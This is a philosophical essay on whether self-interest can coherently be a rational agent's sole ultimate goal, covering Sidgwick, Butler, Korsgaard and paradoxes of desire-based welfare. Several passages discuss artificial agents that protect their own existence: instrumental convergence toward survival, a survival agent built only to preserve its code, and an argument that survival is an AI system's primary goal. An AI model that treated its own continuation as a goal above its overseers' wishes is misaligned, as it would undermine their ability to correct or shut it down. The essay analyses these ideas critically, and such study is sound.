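# Whether Self-Interest Can Be a Rational Agent's Only Ultimate Goal

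## What it means to have self-interest as the only ultimate goal

Self-interest is whatever makes things go well for an agent over its whole existence. Almost everyone gives it some weight. Some philosophers have held that a rational agent should pursue its own interests as its one ultimate goal, and everything else only as a means to them. Others reply that this goal is confused or empty, or that anyone who pursues it will fail to achieve it. The classic modern treatment of the dispute is Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (7th ed., 1907). Sidgwick observed that every side in the ethical debates of ancient Greece assumed that a rational individual would make his own good his supreme aim. The sides disagreed about whether that good was pleasure, virtue or something else.

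The words "for its own sake" matter because they allow an agent with this objective to keep promises, raise children and give to charity, provided it does these things because they benefit it. It would stop caring about a friend's health if it discovered that the friend's health did nothing for it. "Over its whole existence" matters too. Someone who spends the rent on a night out is following his immediate will, meaning what he wants at the moment of choice, and may be doing his self-interest a good deal of harm.

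### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it leads to something else. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, online material for a book on the dangers of AI, has the example of a robot whose one goal is to fetch coffee. The robot will step out of the way of a truck, with no fear of death and no survival instinct, because a flattened robot fetches no coffee. If getting crushed were somehow the best way to deliver the cup, it would let the truck come. So an agent can protect itself with great care and still have no self-interested terminal goal. (The claim that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, survival among them, goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

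Decision theory makes the distinction sharper. In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, describes an agent whose sister has pneumonia. Two outcomes are possible, and the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number, assigns 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies". The agent can give her penicillin, in which case she lives with probability 0.9, or withhold it, in which case she lives with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

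EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

That comes to 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, so the agent gives it. The drug has only instrumental value. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop wanting to give the drug, but its utility function would stay the same.

If giving the injection also kills whoever gives it, the utilities stay the same, because the function ranks outcomes only by whether the sister survives. The agent gives the injection and dies, having correctly maximised expected utility with no self-interest. This shows that maximising utility does not make an agent selfish, though people often infer that it does. Whether an agent is purely self-interested depends on the content of its utility function. If W(O) is how well an outcome O goes for the agent itself, then a purely self-interested agent's U(O) rises with W(O) and depends on nothing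 else. Two outcomes that are equally good for the agent get the same utility, whatever happens to everyone else.

### Three egoisms and a truism

Philosophers use "egoism" for several views about self-interest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the usual definitions. Psychological egoism is the descriptive view that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Ethical egoism is the view that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. Rational egoism is the view that I have most reason to do whatever best serves my interests, and it makes no claim about what I morally ought to do.

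Psychological egoism looks false. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the others, it is hard to see what he gets out of it. The egoist can answer that he could not have lived with the guilt, which may be true of some soldiers, but nobody has shown that it is true of all of them. Daniel Batson and his colleagues also tested experimentally whether people who feel empathy help only to relieve their own distress or to escape blame. High-empathy subjects helped just as much when they could easily leave the distressing situation, and when they thought nobody would find out if they didn't help. Perhaps the subjects did not expect to feel better after leaving, but this is a minor objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reasonably counts the results as very bad news for the theory.

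Defenders of psychological egoism tend to reply that the soldier on the grenade was serving his own interests because he did what he most wanted to do. This is correct if "interests" covers every preference a person has, but then it is correct of every intentional action, and the soldier is exactly as selfish as one who shoves a comrade onto the grenade. Yudkowsky argues that the egoist switches between two claims in the formalism. The egoist begins with a claim about utilities, that people rank outcomes only by their own states of mind. Confronted with a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, he switches to a claim about expected utilities, that she chose the act she valued most. Every agent in the formalism chooses the act with the highest expected utility, so we can't infer from this which outcomes she was trying to bring about.

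The objective is much more demanding than the truism. Yudkowsky's *Fake Selfishness* (2007) asks people who call themselves purely selfish whether they would rather stub a toe or have a stranger tortured for fifty years, given that they would never learn of the torture. It also asks whether they would die now to save the Earth, or live one more comfortable year and die along with it. An agent whose only terminal goal is its own good would choose the stranger's torture and the extra year. Most self-described egoists would presumably hesitate, and any who hesitate for the stranger's sake have some other terminal goal.

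Rational egoism is closer to the objective than the other views, but it is a theory about what everyone has reason to do, while the objective is something a single agent has. An agent could pursue only its own good without any opinion about what other agents should pursue. It could do so even if the theory were false, perhaps because a drowning child gives everyone a reason to help. Conversely, someone might accept the theory and conclude that she would do better if she thought less about her own good.

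### What is good for an agent

None of this settles what an agent's interests are. Philosophers have three standard accounts.

On the first, hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. This was Sidgwick's working definition. His egoist estimates the pleasure and pain that each action will bring him and picks the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure, giving refined pleasures no more weight than coarse ones.

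Desire theories identify an agent's good with getting what it wants. If all desires count, egoism becomes a truism again, and the soldier's death serves his interests. The usual remedy is to count only self-regarding desires. These include my desire for my own pleasure but not my desire that a stranger recover. There is no agreed rule for the cases in between.

Finally there are objective-list theories, on which certain things, such as knowledge or virtue, make a life go better whether or not the person wants them. Critics find this paternalistic: it seems odd to tell a contented person with no false beliefs that her welfare really lies somewhere she has no wish to go. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the field a little differently. It files hedonism under one of the other two headings and adds hybrid theories, on which, say, knowledge is worth more to someone who enjoys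 having it.)

An agent who aims only at what is best for herself needs an account of what that is, and the choice of account affects what she does. Suppose a mathematician in constant pain could finish a proof if she gave up her painkillers. If only pleasure counts, she should probably keep taking them. If desires count, the answer depends on how badly she wants the proof. If knowledge is on the list of things that are good for her, she has a reason to finish even if she has lost interest in the proof.

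### Five meanings of "incoherent"

Critics of self-interest often call it incoherent, and they do not all mean the same thing. There are at least five charges:

1. The objective contradicts itself.
2. It lacks determinate content, so that nothing in particular counts as pursuing it.
3. An agent that has it has reason to drop it.
4. Aiming at it makes it fail.
5. The reasons for it also support something wider, such as everybody's good.

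The most serious objection to egoism is that it contradicts itself, but this is perhaps also the least promising objection. Suppose that two people would each benefit from going to a hockey game and there is one seat left. Egoism seems to recommend that both of them take it, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the egoist's reply that egoism does not rank states of affairs neutrally but only makes a recommendation to each person, just as I can think that my opponent would be wise to make a certain move while hoping that he does not. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued instead that if my having something is good, then everyone ought to promote my having it, which the egoist denies. The egoist can reply that it is good only for me, and that what is good for me need not give anyone else a reason to promote it. In any case, the hockey argument is an objection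 to a theory that tells everyone what to do, so a fan who wants the seat and does not care about the other fan does not contradict himself.

Sidgwick gave the clearest version of the objection that self-interest is an empty goal. He pointed out that "one ought to aim at one's own good" is close to a tautology if "good" means "what one ought to aim at". He also noted that the label "egoistic" fits thinkers who had quite different ends in mind. For Hobbes the end was mainly self-preservation, and for Spinoza it was the perfection of one's own mind. Sidgwick concluded that referring only to the self leaves open what the principle tells people to pursue.

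The claim that aiming at an objective makes an agent fail to achieve it is different from the claim that the agent has reason to drop it. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, but an insomniac may have no way to stop trying. An agent might also have reason to drop an objective that it was pursuing with complete success, for instance because on reflection it could find nothing in the objective's favor.

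Pain illustrates the objection that an egoist's reasons extend to other people's interests. If my reason to relieve my pain is simply how bad it feels, then your pain, which feels just as bad, seems to give me a reason to relieve it too. This would show only that the egoist had no justification for stopping at his own pain, not that he couldn't stop there.

An argument can therefore establish one charge without establishing the others. Sleep, for example, is a clear and consistent goal, even though trying hard to fall asleep can keep you awake. Some of the charges also conflict. A critic who says that aiming at self-interest makes it fail has to know what success would be, and so cannot also say that the same version of the goal has no content.

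### The case for self-interest

People who take self-interest as their only ultimate goal think that reason supports this goal, and that it is not just a personal preference. Sidgwick put their case better than most of them did. He thought common sense assumes that acting for one's own happiness is reasonable and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who defends disinterested conduct. Even moralists agreed, including Bishop Butler, who opposed selfishness but whom Sidgwick quoted as saying that when we sit down "in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not make us unhappy.

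Sidgwick noticed that most people treat concern for one's own happiness as something reason requires, even of those who don't want to be happy. If someone neglects his own happiness only because he does not care about it, most people find him irrational. They don't treat a doctor's instructions this way, since those no longer apply if the patient honestly prefers his comforts to his health.

This view rests on a principle that Sidgwick held to be as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. It concerns one's good "on the whole", and Sidgwick's short version is "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". One may discount a future good because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is later. The principle does not depend on hedonism, since it applies to any good that comes in parts spread over a lifetime. To explain why an agent should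 add up goods across its own life and not across everybody's, Sidgwick appealed to the distinction between one individual and another, which he called "real and fundamental". He held that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's, and he did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not settle what it is ultimately rational for that person to aim at.

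This is a serious argument, but it does not establish self-interest as the *only* terminal goal. Sidgwick found it just as self-evident that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another. He thought that both principles had authority and that ethics would not be fully rational until someone showed that they agree. Elsewhere in the book, he also wondered why anyone should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's. He defended the claim that reason prescribes one's own good as an end, but not the further claim the egoist needs, that it is the only such end.

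Economists like self-interest for more practical reasons. A contributor to the economics site Econlib (2009) wished that the people around him were more selfish, or at least better at it, because a rational, self-interested person is easy to deal with. You can offer him a deal to change his behaviour, and he won't take offence. The post describes a "selfish saint" as someone who holds unbiased beliefs, at least where they have practical consequences, and counts a unit of satisfaction the same whenever it comes, which is Sidgwick's principle in economic terms. But most of the appeal of dealing with such people comes from their clear and stable preferences, which an altruist can also have. You can make a deal with a devoted altruist by offering a donation to her cause.

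The theory of artificial agents offers a different kind of support. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final (or terminal) goal can be. For example, an enormously intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If so, an extremely capable agent that cares only about itself seems possible too, and we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent egoist would come to reject egoism. However, the thesis applies equally to unselfish goals, and Bostrom notes that designers could build an agent that places no final value even on its own survival.

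Bostrom's thesis is also limited to intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately avoids the word "rationality", which many philosophers use for something more. He gives the example of Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all of his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that the man could still be an excellent planner. A pure egoist might likewise plan brilliantly and still miss reasons that a fully rational agent would see. Bostrom adds that some goals may be unstable in an intelligent agent, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis therefore doesn't rule out the objection that an agent has reason to drop self-interest, or the objection that the reasons for self-interest extend to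 other people.

It also assumes that there is a definite goal to combine with the intelligence. Counting sand is definite because anyone can say which of two outcomes has the higher count. To rank outcomes by its own interests, an agent has to know what its interests are. If those interests consist in getting the other things it wants, it has to want some other things first.

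## Whether an agent's interests have any content apart from its other goals

The classic argument that self-interest depends on other wants comes from a sermon in Bishop Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler divided human motives into two kinds. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness, and a person moved by it pursues everything else as a means to it. The "particular affections" are desires for things outside us, such as food, honour, revenge or a neighbour's good, and a person moved by one of them wants the thing itself.

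Joseph Butler observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concluded that enjoyment comes from gratifying particular affections, and that happiness consists only of such gratification. It follows that someone with no desire except self-love could not be happy, since he would have nothing to gratify. Wanting happiness would not make him happy, just as wanting riches does not make a person rich.

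Self-love still has work to do on this view. A man set on revenge may be heading for ruin, and a cool regard for his own happiness might stop him. But it can only weigh up and pursue interests that he already has. (Butler also thought that too much self-love gets in the way of enjoyment even for people with plenty of other desires. That is a separate claim, about how selfish people tend to fare.)

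Feinberg (1978) gave a modern version of the argument in *Psychological Egoism*. He imagined Jones, a man who has no curiosity, hears music as just noise, finds conversation a waste of time, and is unmoved by other people's misery. Jones wants only to be happy. Feinberg thought it obvious that he never would be. He also thought that a desire like Jones's has no object. If Jones wants only satisfaction, we can ask which desires he wants to satisfy. His only desire is for satisfaction, so we have to ask the same question again, without end.

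A desire's satisfaction can be objective or subjective. It is objective when the desire's object comes about, and subjective when the agent is pleased to believe that it has. A desire can have the first without the second, because a wish can come true without the wisher hearing of it, and people who get what they wanted are often disappointed. Jones can have neither until he wants something else, because until then nothing he wanted can come about, and he has nothing to be pleased about.

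Feinberg also retells a perhaps apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud. Lincoln called this pure selfishness, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. But leaving them would have disturbed him only if he cared about the pigs.

### A small model

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, sets out a desire theory precise enough to calculate with. Take the things a person wants for their own sake at a given moment. Her welfare at that moment is the total strength of the desires that come true, minus the total strength of those that don't. If one of the things she wants is her own welfare, then welfare turns up on both sides of the equation. With a single outside desire, a simple version is

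W = a·s + b·W

W is her welfare. The outside desire has strength a, and s measures how far it comes true, from −1 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. Her desire for her own welfare has strength b, and the model assumes that it comes true in proportion to how well off she is. Whenever b is below 1, rearranging gives

W = a·s / (1 − b)

Suppose she wants to play the cello well, with a = 10 and b = 0.5. If she spends the summer practising, s is 0.8 and her welfare is 8/0.5 = 16. If she spends it at the beach, s is 0.2 and her welfare is 4. If she did not care about her own welfare at all (b = 0), the figures would be 8 and 2, and with b = 0.9 they would be 80 and 20. In each case, practising gives her four times as much welfare as the beach. Caring about her own welfare widens the gap between the two summers but doesn't change which is better for her.

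Without the cello, a = 0. If b is 0.5, the equation becomes W = 0.5·W, whose only solution is zero, so every possible summer is worth nothing to her. If b is 1, the equation becomes W = W, which every number solves, so no fact about the summer determines her welfare. In both cases, her welfare does not rank any outcome above another, so self-interest gives her no reason to do one thing rather than another.

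The model identifies welfare with getting what one wants, which hedonists and objective-list theorists reject. It covers a single moment with fixed desires, so it leaves out the most useful thing self-love does, weighing what the agent wants today against what she will want next year. It also has no solution for some values. With the cello back in the model and b = 1, for example, a summer of practice gives W = 8 + W. But the emptiness does not depend on these limitations. Anyone who thinks a desire for one's own welfare should not itself count towards welfare can set b to zero, and an agent with a = 0 still gets W = 0 whatever happens.

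The problem also arises for altruists. Suppose two people each want only the other's welfare, at full strength. Then W₁ = W₂ and W₂ = W₁, which is true whenever the two values are equal, so the equations don't determine how well off either person is. Neither can do anything for the other until one of them wants something else, such as a cup of tea.

### Wanting one's life to go badly

The same feedback can also produce a contradiction. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, quotes a case from Ben Bradley. Epimenides has a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of strength 10 for his life to go badly. If his life goes badly, the second desire is satisfied and his welfare is 10 − 5 = 5, so his life goes well. If his life goes well, the second desire is not satisfied and his welfare is −10 − 5 = −15, so his life goes badly.

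If Epimenides instead has the egoist's desire, that his life go *well*, the contradiction disappears, but he now has two consistent answers where before he had none. His welfare is 5 if his life goes well and −15 if it goes badly, and nothing about the apple determines which. Strong enough outside desires would. If he also got a pear that he wanted with strength 20, the only consistent total would be 25. Wanting one's own harm is like the sentence "this sentence is false", whereas wanting one's own good is like "this sentence is true", which is consistent either way and has nothing outside it to make it true.

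Desire theorists could deny that anyone can have Epimenides' desire to be badly off. Skow takes this reply seriously but finds that it has strange results. A man might be eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20, and also want to be badly off with strength 10. His welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. But as he fills up, his desire for peanuts drops below 10, and the case becomes inconsistent. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, though as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed.

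Skow would rather let desires come true by degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that Epimenides' wish for a bad life comes fully true only at a welfare of −40, and partly true in proportion above that. Then W = −5 − 0.25·W, which gives W = −4. His wish has come one-tenth true, which adds 1 to the −5 from the missing apple. This is the equation from the model above with a negative b. Skow's approach seems a good way to avoid the contradiction, but it doesn't help the pure egoist. If he has no desire for apples or anything else outside himself, his welfare is still zero whatever happens.

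Some philosophers ground welfare in a person's coherent judgements about what is good for her, and not in her desires. They can easily answer Bradley's case, since it makes no sense to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. But Davies challenges them with the case of Pythagoras, who has a horror of the number ten. Nine of the things he judges good for him have happened, and he also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of them happened. If this tenth thing happens, ten have happened, so it doesn't. If it doesn't happen, only nine have, so it does. If the rest of his life is neutral on balance, the theory cannot determine whether his life went well. One could exclude his odd judgement, but Davies points out that Pythagoras really does value avoiding tens and may just have been unlucky.

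### Which desires count

Egoists have a natural reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone whose welfare comes from playing hockey. The egoist can grant that she must want to play hockey, and add that her welfare simply consists in satisfying self-regarding desires like this one. On this view, a is above zero and she is still perfectly selfish.

This preserves most of what people mean by selfishness, but it changes the objective. Someone who wants to play hockey, eat well and be admired has several terminal goals, all about herself, and "my own interests" is a name for the total. The argument also gives her no reason to stick to goals about herself. Butler holds that a neighbour's good is an external thing just as honour is, and that a man who wants the public good as much as another wants honour enjoys success just as much. If self-interest has no content of its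 own, either goal could supply it.

The egoist needs a rule for telling which desires are self-regarding. Otherwise, another person's good can count as a benefit to the egoist just because he wants it. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* retells Parfit's story of a man who meets a sick stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. The stranger is later cured, but the man never hears of it. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, the cure benefits the man, which Parfit found implausible. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, treats the range of things people want as a serious challenge to desire theories.

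The philosopher Mark Overvold had a related worry about self-sacrifice. Suppose a mother spends the money for her own operation on her daughter's, knowing exactly how this will harm her own health. She wants her daughter to recover more than she wants to recover herself. If all her desires count toward her own good, she has done what is best for herself and has sacrificed nothing. Nobody who acts freely and with full knowledge on what she most wants could then sacrifice her own good, though we ordinarily think people can.

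In 1980 Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that cannot happen at a given time unless the person who wants them exists then. The daughter can recover after her mother's death, so the mother's wish for her recovery does not count, while her wish to walk without pain does. Parfit's own rule was to count only desires about one's own life, and he allowed that some of these can come true after one is dead. Heathwood objects to both rules with the example of a sports fan. Her team's victory may matter to her as much as most things in her own life, and it seems good for her when it comes, but it is not an event in her life and would happen without her.

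Overvold's test also depends heavily on how a desire is worded. If the mother wants to live to see her daughter well, she has to exist for this to happen, so the desire counts toward her self-interest. It seems strange that whether her act is a sacrifice should depend on such a small difference. The bigger problem for the egoist is that the rule does not come from the agent's own desires. The mother cares most about her daughter, and her only reason to leave this concern out of her interests is a philosophical theory of welfare.

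### Pleasure

The easiest way to give self-interest some content is to drop the desire theory and identify an agent's interests with pleasure. Butler's argument is weaker here than its reputation suggests, because many pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, mentions a cool breeze and a colourful sunset, which can please people who weren't looking for either. Feinberg distinguished pleasant sensations, such as those of a hot bath, from satisfaction at getting what one wants, and his regress applies only to satisfaction. Jones seems so hopeless partly because Feinberg's description rules out his enjoying the sun or swimming, but if he enjoys hot baths, he has something definite to pursue.

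Even when pleasure depends on a prior desire, that desire can have more than one explanation. Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a claim about why they want it. For example, a widower might take up bridge because a friend promises that it will cheer him up. He comes to want to win, and then enjoys winning. His pleasure depends on his desire to win, but he has that desire because he expected pleasure.

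In the eighteenth century, the Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to block this move by arguing that nobody can expect to enjoy a thing unless he already wants it, because the enjoyment depends on the wanting. Tilley replies that people can expect to enjoy a thing because someone they trust says they will, or because it resembles things they have enjoyed. He concludes that Butler did not refute hedonism, though he thinks the premise about food and stones does block one tempting argument *for* it.

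The premise of that argument is that people usually feel pleasure when their desires come true, and its conclusion is that pleasure was what they wanted all along. The crudest version is plainly mistaken. Feinberg illustrates this with a comparison from William James, who noted that an ocean liner burns coal on every crossing, though nobody would say it crosses the Atlantic in order to burn coal.

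Sober's point only partly helps the egoist. If the widower now wants to win for its own sake, he has a second terminal goal, however he acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about children who learn to care about duty because doing their duty benefits them. To remain a pure hedonist, the widower must want to win only as a means to pleasure, and it is not clear that bridge would still cheer him up. The paradox of hedonism raises the general question of whether people who pursue pleasure fail to find it. Either way, his goal of pleasure has content, since he can enjoy one evening of bridge more than another.

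How far this content is independent of desire depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, like the smell of lilac, it does not depend on what the agent wants. Parfit doubted this because he could find no feeling common to quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. As Heathwood explains, Parfit thought that an experience is painful if the person having it wants not to have it, and he treated pleasure in a similar way. As evidence he mentioned drugs after which people report the same sensations but no longer mind them. On this view pleasure depends on desire. The view is not circular, because a bather wants *this warmth* and not his own welfare, but it implies that an agent that neither liked nor disliked any of its experiences would have no interests.

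If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, hedonism faces the objection critics usually raise against objective-list theories, that they count things as good for people regardless of what those people care about. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) points out that if hedonism is true, happiness is what is good for me even if, after careful thought, I care more about truth. An agent that already wants only pleasure won't object to this, but its desires make it only a pleasure-seeker. To show that pleasure is also in its interest, it needs a theory of welfare, and its desires don't supply one.

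### Objective goods

Objective-list theories end the regress more directly. If knowledge is on the list, an agent can pursue its own good by learning things.

The goal of self-interest may have content even before the agent can list what her welfare consists in. Skow imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who knows some philosophy and wants his welfare to be negative. He doesn't know which theory of welfare is true or how to make himself worse off, but he understands the question, and it is hard to deny that he wants what he thinks he wants. An egoist could want her welfare to be high in the same way. Her goal would have content as long as some theory of welfare is correct, even if she didn't know which, and she would have a practical reason to find out.

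An agent that pursues only its own interests has to accept whatever those interests turn out to be, and they may not be selfish in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a tradition, running from Socrates to the nineteenth-century British Idealists, on which a person's welfare consists in having the moral virtues. If that is correct, a purely self-interested agent will be honest, brave and generous. Most people who recommend self-interest don't have this in mind, but they can't rule it out by appealing to what the agent wants.

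### Survival

Survival seems to be the simplest content an agent's interests could have. An agent can want to keep existing without wanting to do anything in particular with its time. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) defined a survival agent, an artificial agent whose sole task is to preserve its own code. A simple utility function for such an agent assigns 1 to outcomes in which its code is intact and 0 to the rest. This function ranks outcomes without reference to welfare or any other desire, so the regress does not arise.

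Some people think survival is the only final goal anything could have. In an essay on the goals of AI systems, Freestone argues that theorists such as Bostrom have it backwards when they treat survival as a means to an AI system's other goals. He describes bacteria that live inside a Hawaiian squid. Their glow hides the squid from predators below, and the squid gives them sugar in return. The glow helps the bacteria survive, and nobody would suppose that they survive in order to glow. Since everything that lasts has to keep itself going before it can do anything else, he concludes that survival comes first and that other goals appear only when they serve it.

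Freestone admits that his premise is close to a tautology, and his conclusion does not follow from it. A liner must burn coal to cross the Atlantic, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the trip. What an agent needs in order to pursue a goal is likewise distinct from the goal itself. Natural selection may explain why most animals avoid death, but an agent that gives its sister penicillin at the cost of its own life has a clear goal and does not survive achieving it. Freestone himself mentions predators that wipe out their own prey, and he allows that a powerful AI system might destroy itself by pouring its resources into a doomed project.

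An agent could have survival as its only terminal goal, but it doesn't have to. It is much less clear whether such an agent would be pursuing its *interests*. It would be indifferent between a thousand years of conversation and a thousand years in a locked vault, provided its code was intact in both. Most people would not think that a thousand years of dreamless coma did them any good, and they would give up some of that time for a week awake. They value going on living largely for what they expect to do and feel, and a bare survival goal includes none of that. The claim that continued existence is good for an agent whatever it is like adds another item to an objective list, rather than deriving that good from the agent's own desires.

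## Whether means-end reasoning leads to self-interest

Many economists and philosophers assume, in some form, that an agent can arrive at self-interest without any theory of what is good for it. On this view, reason requires an agent to pursue its goals efficiently, and an agent that gets as much as possible of what it wants has served its own interests. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) argued in *The Myth of Egoism* that this is a mistake. She criticised the principle that a rational agent maximises the satisfaction of its own desires and interests, which she called the egoistic principle.

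### The missing end

Means-end reasoning follows the instrumental principle, which says that people should take the means to their ends. If Anna intends to catch a train and knows that only a taxi will get her to the station in time, she should take the taxi or give up on the train. The principle doesn't determine whether the train is worth catching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the reasons for taking a means come from the reasons for pursuing the end. If the instrumental principle were the only truth about reasons, there would be no reasons for pursuing any end, and so nobody would have a reason to do anything.

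Egoism adds an end to the instrumental principle, the greatest possible satisfaction of the agent's desires, and ranks this end above each particular thing the agent wants. Neither the end nor its ranking follows from that principle. Korsgaard therefore thinks it inconsistent, at least on the surface, to hold both that all practical reasoning is about means and that everyone should maximise their own satisfaction. Shaver (2011) argues in *The instrumental theory* that if people want anything besides their own good, means-end reasoning can make it rational to act against that good.

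Egoists answer that maximum satisfaction is simply the most the agent can get of what she already wants, so it isn't an extra end. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that since each person desires his own happiness, the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable. But the largest sum may require some people to give up their own happiness, and those people may not desire the sum at all. Similarly, maximizing one person's satisfaction may require her to give up some of the things she wants. Suppose Anna wants to smoke, run marathons and live to ninety. The plan that satisfies her desires best probably leaves out smoking. But the instrumental principle applies to smoking as much as to her other two ends, so it can't explain why smoking is the one she should give up.

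Kant tried to connect means-end reasoning to self-interest by claiming that everyone has happiness as an end by natural necessity, so that prudence consists in taking the means to it. Korsgaard finds this unclear. If Kant meant that we can't help *desiring* happiness, the desire for happiness is one among many, and people often desire things without intending to do what it takes to get them. If he meant that we can't help *choosing* happiness as an end, he contradicted his own view that people adopt their ends freely. Even if everyone had happiness as an end, it would not automatically outrank their other ends.

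### What people "really" want

Korsgaard suspects that most egoists rely on the psychological assumption that people really want only what fits with their happiness. If that is true, Anna doesn't really want to smoke, and finding the means to what she wants is the same as finding the means to her happiness.

If someone reaches for a glass of white vinegar believing it is vodka, we can correctly tell her that she doesn't really want to drink it. The egoist also has to say that a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin, and that a man whose affair is about to destroy his marriage doesn't really want the affair. Korsgaard calls the idea that human desires fit self-interest this neatly "not only false but hilarious". The addict may know exactly what heroin is doing to him and want it anyway. People who insist that he doesn't "really" want it mean that it is irrational for him to want it. This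 is a judgement about his ends, which the instrumental principle cannot support. Korsgaard thinks that the egoist has confused deliberating about what to want and do with finding out what one wanted all along.

The psychological claim would be a problem for the egoistic principle even if it were true, because nobody could then knowingly act against their own happiness. The woman with the vinegar might add vermouth and olives to it, but her reasoning would still be in order, since her only error is about what is in the glass. The addict would likewise take heroin only because he had miscalculated its effect on his happiness. People could be mistaken about what the egoistic principle requires, but they could never knowingly violate it. Korsgaard argues that a principle must be possible to violate if it is to be a requirement of reason. This one would only predict what people will do once they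 have the facts. The "ought" in "you ought to see a dentist" would express an expectation, as it does in "he ought to be home by now", said of someone who left the office an hour ago. Predictability doesn't make behaviour rational, either. Even if people always cried and stamped their feet when criticised, it would not follow that they should.

This is a good objection to egoism as a theory of what reason requires, but it doesn't show that an agent couldn't have self-interest as its goal. An agent that never knowingly acted against its own interests would have that goal in the fullest sense, though its reliability in pursuing the goal would not be evidence that the goal was rational.

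### Two meanings of "interest"

The gap is easy to miss because "interest" has two meanings. It can refer to a psychological fact, as when we say that Anna has an interest in cigarettes because she craves them. It can also refer to what reason favours, as when we say that Anna has an interest in giving up smoking, whether or not she wants to. With the second meaning, "maximise your interests" amounts to "do what reason favours", which an altruist could accept too. Korsgaard points out that this is an empty tautology, much as Sidgwick did with "good".

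To avoid the tautology, the egoist has to begin with plain desires and work out what reason favours from them. Suppose Anna's desire to smoke has a strength of 6, her desire to run marathons 5 and her desire to live to ninety 8, and that smoking rules out the other two. Running and a long life add up to 13, so they form what Korsgaard calls the "maximum compossible set", the best combination of desires that can all be satisfied together. The desire to smoke is left out, even though it is stronger than the desire to run. The egoist can conclude that Anna has an interest in running and none in smoking only after doing this sum. If he builds that ranking into her "interests" from the start, he has assumed the result. The word "preference" carries the same risk, since it can mean a ranking by strength or a ranking by what ought to come first.

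### Why prefer the larger total?

An egoist could give up on deriving the principle and hold that it is a requirement of reason in its own right. Korsgaard thinks the egoist would then have to accept a motive other than desire. Suppose you have a bad tooth and are afraid of the dentist's drill. She argues that if your desire to avoid toothache were enough to get you to the dentist, you would not have felt tempted to stay at home, so you must be moved by the thought that going is better for you overall. Egoists often prefer their view to morality because they think it requires no motive except desire. If Korsgaard is right, both views require people to act on a judgement about what they should do.

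The egoist also has to explain why the larger total is better. If he believes that satisfying any desire is good for the person who has it, then smoking is good for Anna too, and she has a reason to smoke that competes with her reasons to stop. Adding that more satisfaction is better than less doesn't help, because Anna can agree that she would get more satisfaction by quitting and still ask why she should give up something she wants for the sake of the total.

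The egoist's last option is to say that only the desires in the best set give Anna reasons to act. Her desire to smoke would move her but give her no reason to smoke. Korsgaard accepts that this position is consistent but calls it dogmatic. The egoist began by building Anna's good out of things that were good because she wanted them, and he now says that wanting a thing does not make it good. If Anna asks why she should be prudent, he can only repeat that the best set is her good.

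### The soldier and the devil

It is also unclear what "satisfaction" is. Korsgaard retells a story that the political philosopher John Rawls used in his classes. The night before a man leaves for a war in which he may die, the devil offers him a choice. While he is away, either his family will thrive but he will hear that they are miserable, or they will be miserable but he will hear that they are thriving. Either way, the devil will make him forget the conversation.

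The man loves his family, so he should obviously choose the first option. But if he is trying to maximise subjective satisfaction, the pleased belief that he has got what he wants, he should choose the second. Korsgaard thinks this gets things upside down. Good news from home would please him only because he cares how his family is actually doing, which was Butler's point about enjoyment. Someone who consistently chose the pleased belief over the fact would lose his grip on reality. (A machine that altered its own standard of success would raise a similar problem.)

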